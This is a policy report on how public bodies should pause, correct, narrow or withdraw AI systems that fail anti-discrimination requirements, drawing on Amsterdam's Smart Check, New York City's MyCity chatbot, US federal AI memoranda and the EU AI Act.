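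A month later, another official, Alex Foard, could not say what testing the city had done before launch. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), Foard reported fewer errors but had no figures, and described users' experience as "generally quite positive". User satisfaction is a poor measure of this fault, because a landlord who does not want to accept vouchers may be satisfied with a wrong answer that allows refusal.

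In March 2025 New York City expanded the chatbot from business questions to city services in general. That December, the city's Comptroller, who is its chief auditor, concluded that the chatbot was still in beta and still not consistently accurate (*Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, 2025).

New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, shut down the chatbot in early 2026 to help close a $12 billion budget gap. In January he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the outlets' coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February the chatbot was gone, and its page said that the beta test had ended. Mamdani's stated reasons were money and usefulness, so the closure is not an example of a government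 withdrawing a generative system because of discrimination.

### How the two responses compare

| | Smart Check | MyCity |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | The city's own analysts; Lighthouse Reports later confirmed it and found more | Journalists |
| When | Before the pilot, and again during it | Five months after launch |
| First response | Corrected the model and tested it again | Added warnings, changed the model and limited its answers |
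| What ended it | The city could not rule out discrimination, and the model was hardly better than staff | Cost and poor answers, after press coverage and a change of mayor |

The two cities acted differently largely because they placed the burden of proof differently. In Amsterdam, once the first tests had found bias, Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct it, so an inconclusive pilot result counted against the model. In New York, the chatbot stayed online unless someone could show that it was failing badly enough to be taken down, and officials answered each new error with a promise of improvement. Amsterdam officials were also mindful of a recent national scandal. Groot Wassink said openly that other parties would have been right to criticise him if he had continued the project.

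Both cities gave up systems that did not work well. Smart Check led to more investigations but was not much better at choosing them, and MyCity often could not answer basic questions. Officials would find it much harder to withdraw a system that saved thousands of hours a year but put one group at a disadvantage.

The people affected seem to have received very little. Neither Lighthouse Reports' account nor The Markup's mentions any notice or compensation. Amsterdam had the applications, so it could have identified and told the people its model had wrongly flagged. New York would have struggled to do the same, because the city recorded the questions but no identifying information about users, as Fraser explained in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). That protects users' privacy, but it meant that a public correction was the only practical way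 to reach landlords who had received the wrong answer. The tenants they turned away had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

In the Netherlands, a woman who suspected that Smart Check had singled her out also had fewer options than a migrant with the same suspicion. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights hears discrimination complaints for free, including those about race discrimination in social benefits. It cannot hear complaints about sex discrimination in social security, as the minister acknowledged in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter to parliament. The woman could go to court or to the national ombudsman, who does not apply the equal treatment act. The minister announced a bill that would let the Institute hear complaints about government decisions on every ground in that act,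 including sex and nationality, the two on which Smart Check's pilot showed bias.

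## What should a public body do if a model cannot meet anti-discrimination requirements?

A public body that cannot make a system comply with anti-discrimination law has to stop using it for the decisions concerned. Equality law already implies this, and several newer rules on AI state it explicitly. The body also has to keep serving applicants in the meantime and correct the decisions it has already made.

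### Rules on stopping

Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to plan for discontinuing any high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and to stop using it if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". They must also stop using any high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, even if nobody has found a fault in its output. After the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. FedScoop's article does not link any agency's withdrawals to discrimination.

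OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, was stricter about bias than M-25-21, which replaced it. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups in realistic conditions, and to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions.

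Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the 2024 memorandum with the new one and found more continuity than the change of president would suggest. Both prohibit the use of AI that lacks the minimum safeguards. But the new text omits the separate rule on discriminatory AI and no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias". Some of these cuts may only have removed repetition, though Friedler and Selbst think the administration probably meant to weaken the protection. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she is not a neutral judge, but anyone can verify the cuts by comparing the two texts.

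The change matters most for indirect discrimination. Suppose the rent-receipt instruction turns away far more applicants from one ethnic group. Under the 2024 text, an agency had to address this as harmful bias even if no court would have found it unlawful. Friedler and Selbst read the current text as limited to discrimination that is already illegal. Since the administration rejects disparate impact as a theory of discrimination, an agency could conclude that it has nothing to correct.

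In the EU, public bodies will have their own duty to stop using a risky system when the main rules on high-risk benefits systems begin to apply in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Risk" includes risks to fundamental rights, so a failed discrimination test could be enough to trigger these duties. If a system breaks the Act's rules, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can also order action, and must alert the Commission and other member states if the problem extends beyond their country, according to the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

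The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each state that ratifies it to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on AI uses that the state considers incompatible with human rights. The convention does not require the state to impose either.

Two UN statements go further, but neither is binding. In 2021, the UN human rights office called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. In March 2024, the General Assembly called on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. The 2024 wording is less demanding, because a government could keep using a faulty system for years while insisting that it could still be corrected.

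### Waivers and exemptions

Both American memoranda allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary where the law allows. The 2024 memorandum also let agencies request one extension of up to a year.

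A waiver lifts a requirement of the memorandum, but it does not make discrimination lawful. It therefore makes most sense to waive procedural safeguards. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned.

Departments can write looser waiver rules for their own policies. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in force since September lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including a prohibition. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that such a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no public notice and no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting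 rules should cover waivers of the safeguards in M-25-21, but they may not cover waivers of the department's additional prohibitions. The US National Archives is much stricter, allowing its chief AI officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

An agency can also avoid the stopping rule by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that AI used to screen résumés is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and bases the decision on them. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the safeguards apply.

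That distinction is reasonable, but an agency can easily misjudge which side a system falls on. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people had the résumés in front of them and still reproduced a moderately biased system's preferences almost exactly. OPM's template wording commits an agency to revisit its decision if audits show that the review does not work as described. The agency can test the review by giving officials the same files with and without the AI's recommendation. If the recommendation often changes the result, the review is not independent.

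### Pausing the assistant

None of these rules specifies the order in which a public body should act. Suppose the benefits office set a limit of 4 percentage points, and its assistant's retest finds a gap of 3 points with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. The assistant fails because the interval extends above the limit. If the assistant is not yet in use, the office should not deploy it. If it is in use, an official should switch off the recommendations the same day.

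The office can pause the model on modest evidence, because a pause is easy to reverse. A failed test that staff have repeated or a complaint that they can reproduce is enough. Restarting should require more. The office should have results from new test cases in which the whole interval lies below the limit, and it should have corrected every known cause of discrimination.

Caseworkers then have to decide applications without the assistant. The office receives 20,000 applications a year, or about 385 a week. If reading each one in full takes 20 extra minutes, the pause adds about 128 hours of work a week, or more than three full-time jobs. If the office can manage only 300 applications a week, about 680 people will be waiting after eight weeks. For someone who cannot pay the rent, such a delay can be as harmful as a refusal.

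The office therefore needs a working manual process before it launches the assistant. It could decide 5% of applications entirely by hand throughout the year to keep caseworkers in practice.

For applications already in progress, staff should remove the assistant's summary and recommendation and give the original file to a caseworker who has seen neither. The office should also extend the appeal deadline for people it has recently refused.

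If there are too few caseworkers, the office could temporarily keep the recommendations to pay and have people decide all the recommended refusals afresh. In the earlier test of 1,000 pairs, 70 applications got a recommendation for payment only under the majority name and 40 only under the minority name. Suppose caseworkers ignore the names and approve half of the refused versions of these applications. The gap falls to

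(70 − 40) × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 percentage points.

This halves the gap, but an applicant's name can still determine whether they get paid, so the arrangement is suitable only for a short emergency. The office should also send caseworkers some applications that the assistant would approve. Otherwise they will know that the assistant would refuse every application they receive.

### Finding the cause

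The fault may lie in the model, in the office's instructions and documents, or in the task itself. To find out, the office can run the same pairs with two models and two sets of instructions, one of them stripped to the legal conditions for payment. These invented results show three possible patterns, with gaps in percentage points:

| Likely fault | Current model, current instructions | Current model, plain instructions | Other model, current instructions | Other model, plain instructions |
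|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Model | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Task | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

If the gap appears only in the first column of figures, the combination of that model and those instructions probably caused it, as with the fairness instruction in the emergency triage audit.

The office needs more pairs to compare two combinations than to run an ordinary test. If each combination has its own 1,000 pairs and a standard error of 1.04 points, the difference between two combinations has a margin of about 2.9 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish 3.0 from 0.3 reliably. With 4,000 pairs each, the margin is about 1.4 points.

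A fault in the task is the hardest to correct. Suppose the office asks the assistant whether an applicant's account is "credible". Nothing in the file defines credibility, so any model's answer depends on how the account comes across, and switching models may change little. The office could instead ask whether the file contains evidence of the rent, because a caseworker can check the answer.

Matched-pair tests don't detect the discriminatory effects of neutral rules such as the rent-receipt instruction, so the office has to compare outcomes across groups, both with and without the rule.

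### Choosing between correction, narrower use and withdrawal

Each remedy requires different evidence:

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A repeated test failure or a reproducible complaint | A named official who is always reachable |
| Correct and restart | A known cause, and a pass on new cases | The head of the service, with a lawyer and a tester from outside the team |
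| Narrow the use | A pass for the remaining task, without longer waits for one group | The same people |
| Change the model | A pass on the complete test, including summaries | The same people |
| End the use | A fault in the task, or no successful correction by the deadline | The head of the public body, with published reasons |

Vought encourages agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of AI in the services whose results they are accountable for. This works well for pausing an assistant, because someone close to the service can act within hours. But the same official is responsible for the backlog and the budget, and has a strong reason to restart it early. Restarting should require the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the assistant.

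The office should set a deadline and a maximum number of attempts before it starts correcting the assistant. If the true gap is 4 points and none of ten attempted corrections changes it, each retest still has about a 2.5% chance of producing an interval wholly below 4 by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten retests passes is about 22%.

Narrowing the use means keeping the assistant only for work it does fairly. It might handle clear-cut applications while caseworkers decide borderline ones. This can create a new disadvantage if one group has a larger share of borderline cases. Suppose assisted decisions take one week and manual ones three. If 60% of the minority's applications and 30% of the majority's need a manual decision, the minority waits 2.2 weeks on average and the majority 1.6. The office would have to add staff to the manual queue or justify the difference.

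Dropping the recommendations but keeping the summaries is another form of narrower use. It works only if the summaries pass their own test.

If every other model also fails the complete test, or if the office cannot get enough access to test them properly, it should stop using a model for the task. Amsterdam did so when it could not rule out discrimination after its pilot. The office should publish its reasons and test results so that other public bodies do not buy the same system for the same task.

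### Putting past decisions right

Stopping the assistant does not help the people it has already harmed. To find them, the office needs to know how far back to review decisions. If the assistant passed in January and failed in July, and the log shows that the provider changed the model in April, the office can start with decisions from April. If the log shows no cause, the office has to start with decisions from January.

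Suppose 10% of the office's applicants belong to the minority in question. That is about 500 applications in three months, of which about 205 (41%) were refused. Judging by the matched pairs, at most about one in six of the people refused, or 35, would have got a payment under a majority name. Nobody can reliably tell which ones from the outcomes alone, so the office should reconsider all 205. At 40 minutes per file, this would take one caseworker less than four weeks.

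The office could run the old files through the assistant with the applicants' names changed to decide which ones to review first. It should not use the results to exclude anyone from review, since the output varies from run to run and the model may have changed again. It should also let applicants with majority names ask for the same review, because the law protects them too.

A different caseworker should make each new decision from the original application, without the assistant's summary. If the person was entitled to the payment, the office should pay from the date it was due. It should also remove the faulty summary from the file, or the next review may repeat the omission. Some people will have suffered further losses, such as debt or eviction, and whether they can claim compensation depends on national law.

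The office should send each person a letter in plain language, translated where necessary. The letter should explain that the office used AI, what the test found, that someone is already reconsidering the decision, and how to add evidence and appeal. The office should not wait for people to ask, since those who lost most may be the least able to write back.

In M-24-10, OMB required US federal agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, and to tell them about any right to appeal. Friedler and Selbst point out that M-25-21 dropped this duty, along with the option to refuse an AI-enabled decision. Agencies must still give people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But someone who does not know AI played a part has little reason to suspect discrimination, especially if the refusal letter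 looks ordinary.

Some of the people affected will not appear in any file. If the office's chatbot wrongly told people they did not qualify, the office has to correct the error publicly, on the chatbot's page and through advice centres. It should accept late applications from anyone who relied on the answer.

All of this requires records, so the office should suspend the automatic deletion of its logs as soon as it finds a fault. In the United States, the National Archives issued guidance on AI records in August 2026. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that there is no single approach for all agencies. According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), AI used for "personal convenience" does not have to follow the retention rules.

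This exception makes sense for an official who asks a chatbot to tidy up a calendar. But a caseworker who pastes an application into a general assistant for a summary may also consider that personal convenience. The office could not then identify which decisions the assistant influenced. It should treat any AI output about an applicant as part of the case record if someone reads it while making the decision.

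### Contract terms that make stopping possible

A public body that has not negotiated the right to stop using a model may be unable to afford to stop. Vought recommends contract terms that protect an agency's data, prevent dependence on one vendor and support continued testing after purchase. Friedler and Selbst note that a companion memorandum goes further by requiring contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

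The benefits office should ask for a record of the exact model version that produced each answer. Without this record, the office may have to reopen many more decisions than necessary.

The public body should also ask the provider for notice of every change that could affect the output, including changes under the same model name, with enough time to test the model and correct any problems. If matched-pair tests take two weeks, human ratings four, and a correction and retest another six, the public body needs at least 12 weeks' notice, which is more than Facchini found in Anthropic's or Google's terms. If the provider will not promise enough time, the public body should have a second model already tested.

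The contract should let the office, its auditors and the equality body test the complete system without the supplier's permission. It should also let them publish the results and share them with applicants and courts. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause could stop the office from explaining to people why it is reopening their cases. The supplier should not have a copy of the office's confidential test cases.

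Finally, the office needs to be able to leave the contract without a penalty. If it has committed to pay €400,000 a year whether or not it uses the assistant, it will pay for both the software and the extra caseworkers during a pause. Charges should stop when the assistant fails an agreed discrimination test, and the office should be able to end the contract if the supplier cannot correct the fault in time. It should also be able to take its instructions, documents, logs and test results with it in a form another system can use.

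A large AI company is unlikely to agree to all these terms for a small town. The town could buy jointly with other public bodies, or choose a supplier that lets customers switch between several models. If it can get neither notice nor access for testing, it should not use the system for decisions about people's rights.

### If caseworkers discriminate more

The main objection to withdrawing a model is that the alternative may be worse. Human decision-makers also discriminate, as the résumé callback experiments showed, and Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose own selections had been biased. For example, if a public body withdraws an assistant with a gap of 3 points, the staff who take over may have a gap of 5.

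This is a serious objection, but it depends on evidence that few public bodies have. Suppose the benefits office measures a gap of 5 points (interval 2 to 8) for caseworkers alone and 3 points (interval 1 to 5) for caseworkers with the assistant. The difference is 2 points and, if the two tests are independent, its interval is about −1.6 to 5.6, so the assistant might have reduced discrimination or made it slightly worse.

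For a proper comparison, the office would assign similar applications at random to caseworkers with and without the assistant. Experts would then decide a sample again without knowing the applicant's name or which process the office had used. The office should compare wrongful refusals in each group as well as the gap between groups. If it decides 5% of applications by hand, only about 100 a year will come from the minority, so it also needs matched pairs of applications, made from closed files and mixed into caseworkers' normal work with the staff's prior agreement.

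Whether the assistant appears worth keeping also depends on the alternative it is compared with. M-24-10 called for agencies to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies, at least where they could not quantify its benefits. M-25-21 calls for a comparison with existing agency processes. Friedler and Selbst are unsure whether the new wording changes much in practice, but it can make the test easier to pass if the existing manual process is badly run. The office should therefore also compare the assistant with caseworkers who cannot see names and who have a second person check every refusal. If this reduces the gap to 1 point, the assistant's improvement over the old process does not justify keeping it.

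The office can most easily defend keeping the assistant if the assistant clearly reduces wrongful refusals for the disadvantaged group and no available process does better. In an indirect discrimination claim, evidence of both could help the office show that it could not have achieved its aim in a less harmful way.

A lower overall error rate does not excuse treating a particular person worse because of her name. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 eligible minority applicants when working alone, and 40 when using the assistant. Those 40 may include 25 people whom caseworkers alone would have paid. If the assistant refused one of them because of her name, she has still suffered direct discrimination, and the applicants who benefited from the change cannot waive her claim.

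The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency used a written test for promotions, which 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted about 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. The Court held that this final result was no defence against the claims of black employees who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. The case concerned disparate impact in employment, not benefits, but the reasoning applies well to an assistant that improves outcomes on average.

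If the office has evidence that its caseworkers discriminate, it must also correct them. It might have the assistant reread refused claims and flag any it would have paid. In this role, the assistant could prompt a second look but never recommend a refusal. The office would still have to test it, since an assistant that favours majority names would flag more of the refused claims from people with those names.

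### Urgent services and temporary exceptions

The case for continuing is strongest when a sudden stop could endanger people. A service that uses AI to sort emergency calls, for example, may not have enough operators to manage without it. The first ground for an American waiver is that a safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall. This rests on the same reasoning as the objection about caseworkers, so it needs the same kind of evidence. That includes figures for the group the system disadvantages, because overall risk can fall while the risk to that group rises.

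The second ground, an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, is weaker. It is based on inconvenience to the agency and requires no comparison with the harm to the people affected. An agency could stretch it to cover almost any busy service, so a public body should not rely on it to keep using a system it knows is discriminatory.

A public body can often keep using the model for some cases and have people handle the rest. For example, if a dispatch service's AI shows bias mainly in ambiguous calls, as the models in the audit of emergency calls did, the service could use the AI only for clear calls and send ambiguous ones to its operators.

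The benefits office could make a small advance payment to everyone who applies during the pause and decide on the full amount later. With 385 applications a week and an advance of €100, this would cost €38,500 a week. If 40% of applicants turned out not to qualify, the office would lose at most €15,400 a week, or about €123,000 over eight weeks. It can weigh this loss against the harm of continuing to use the assistant.

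If no such option exists, a temporary exception should cover one system and one task and expire automatically after a few weeks. OPM's template for waiver requests includes a stated scope and duration, and compensating controls such as human review, audit logs and monitoring. The template's only fixed interval for reassessment is a year, which is too long for a known fault in an urgent service. Someone outside the service should approve the exception, and the public body should publish it. Staff should mark every decision made under the exception so that they can reconsider the refusals as soon as the emergency ends.
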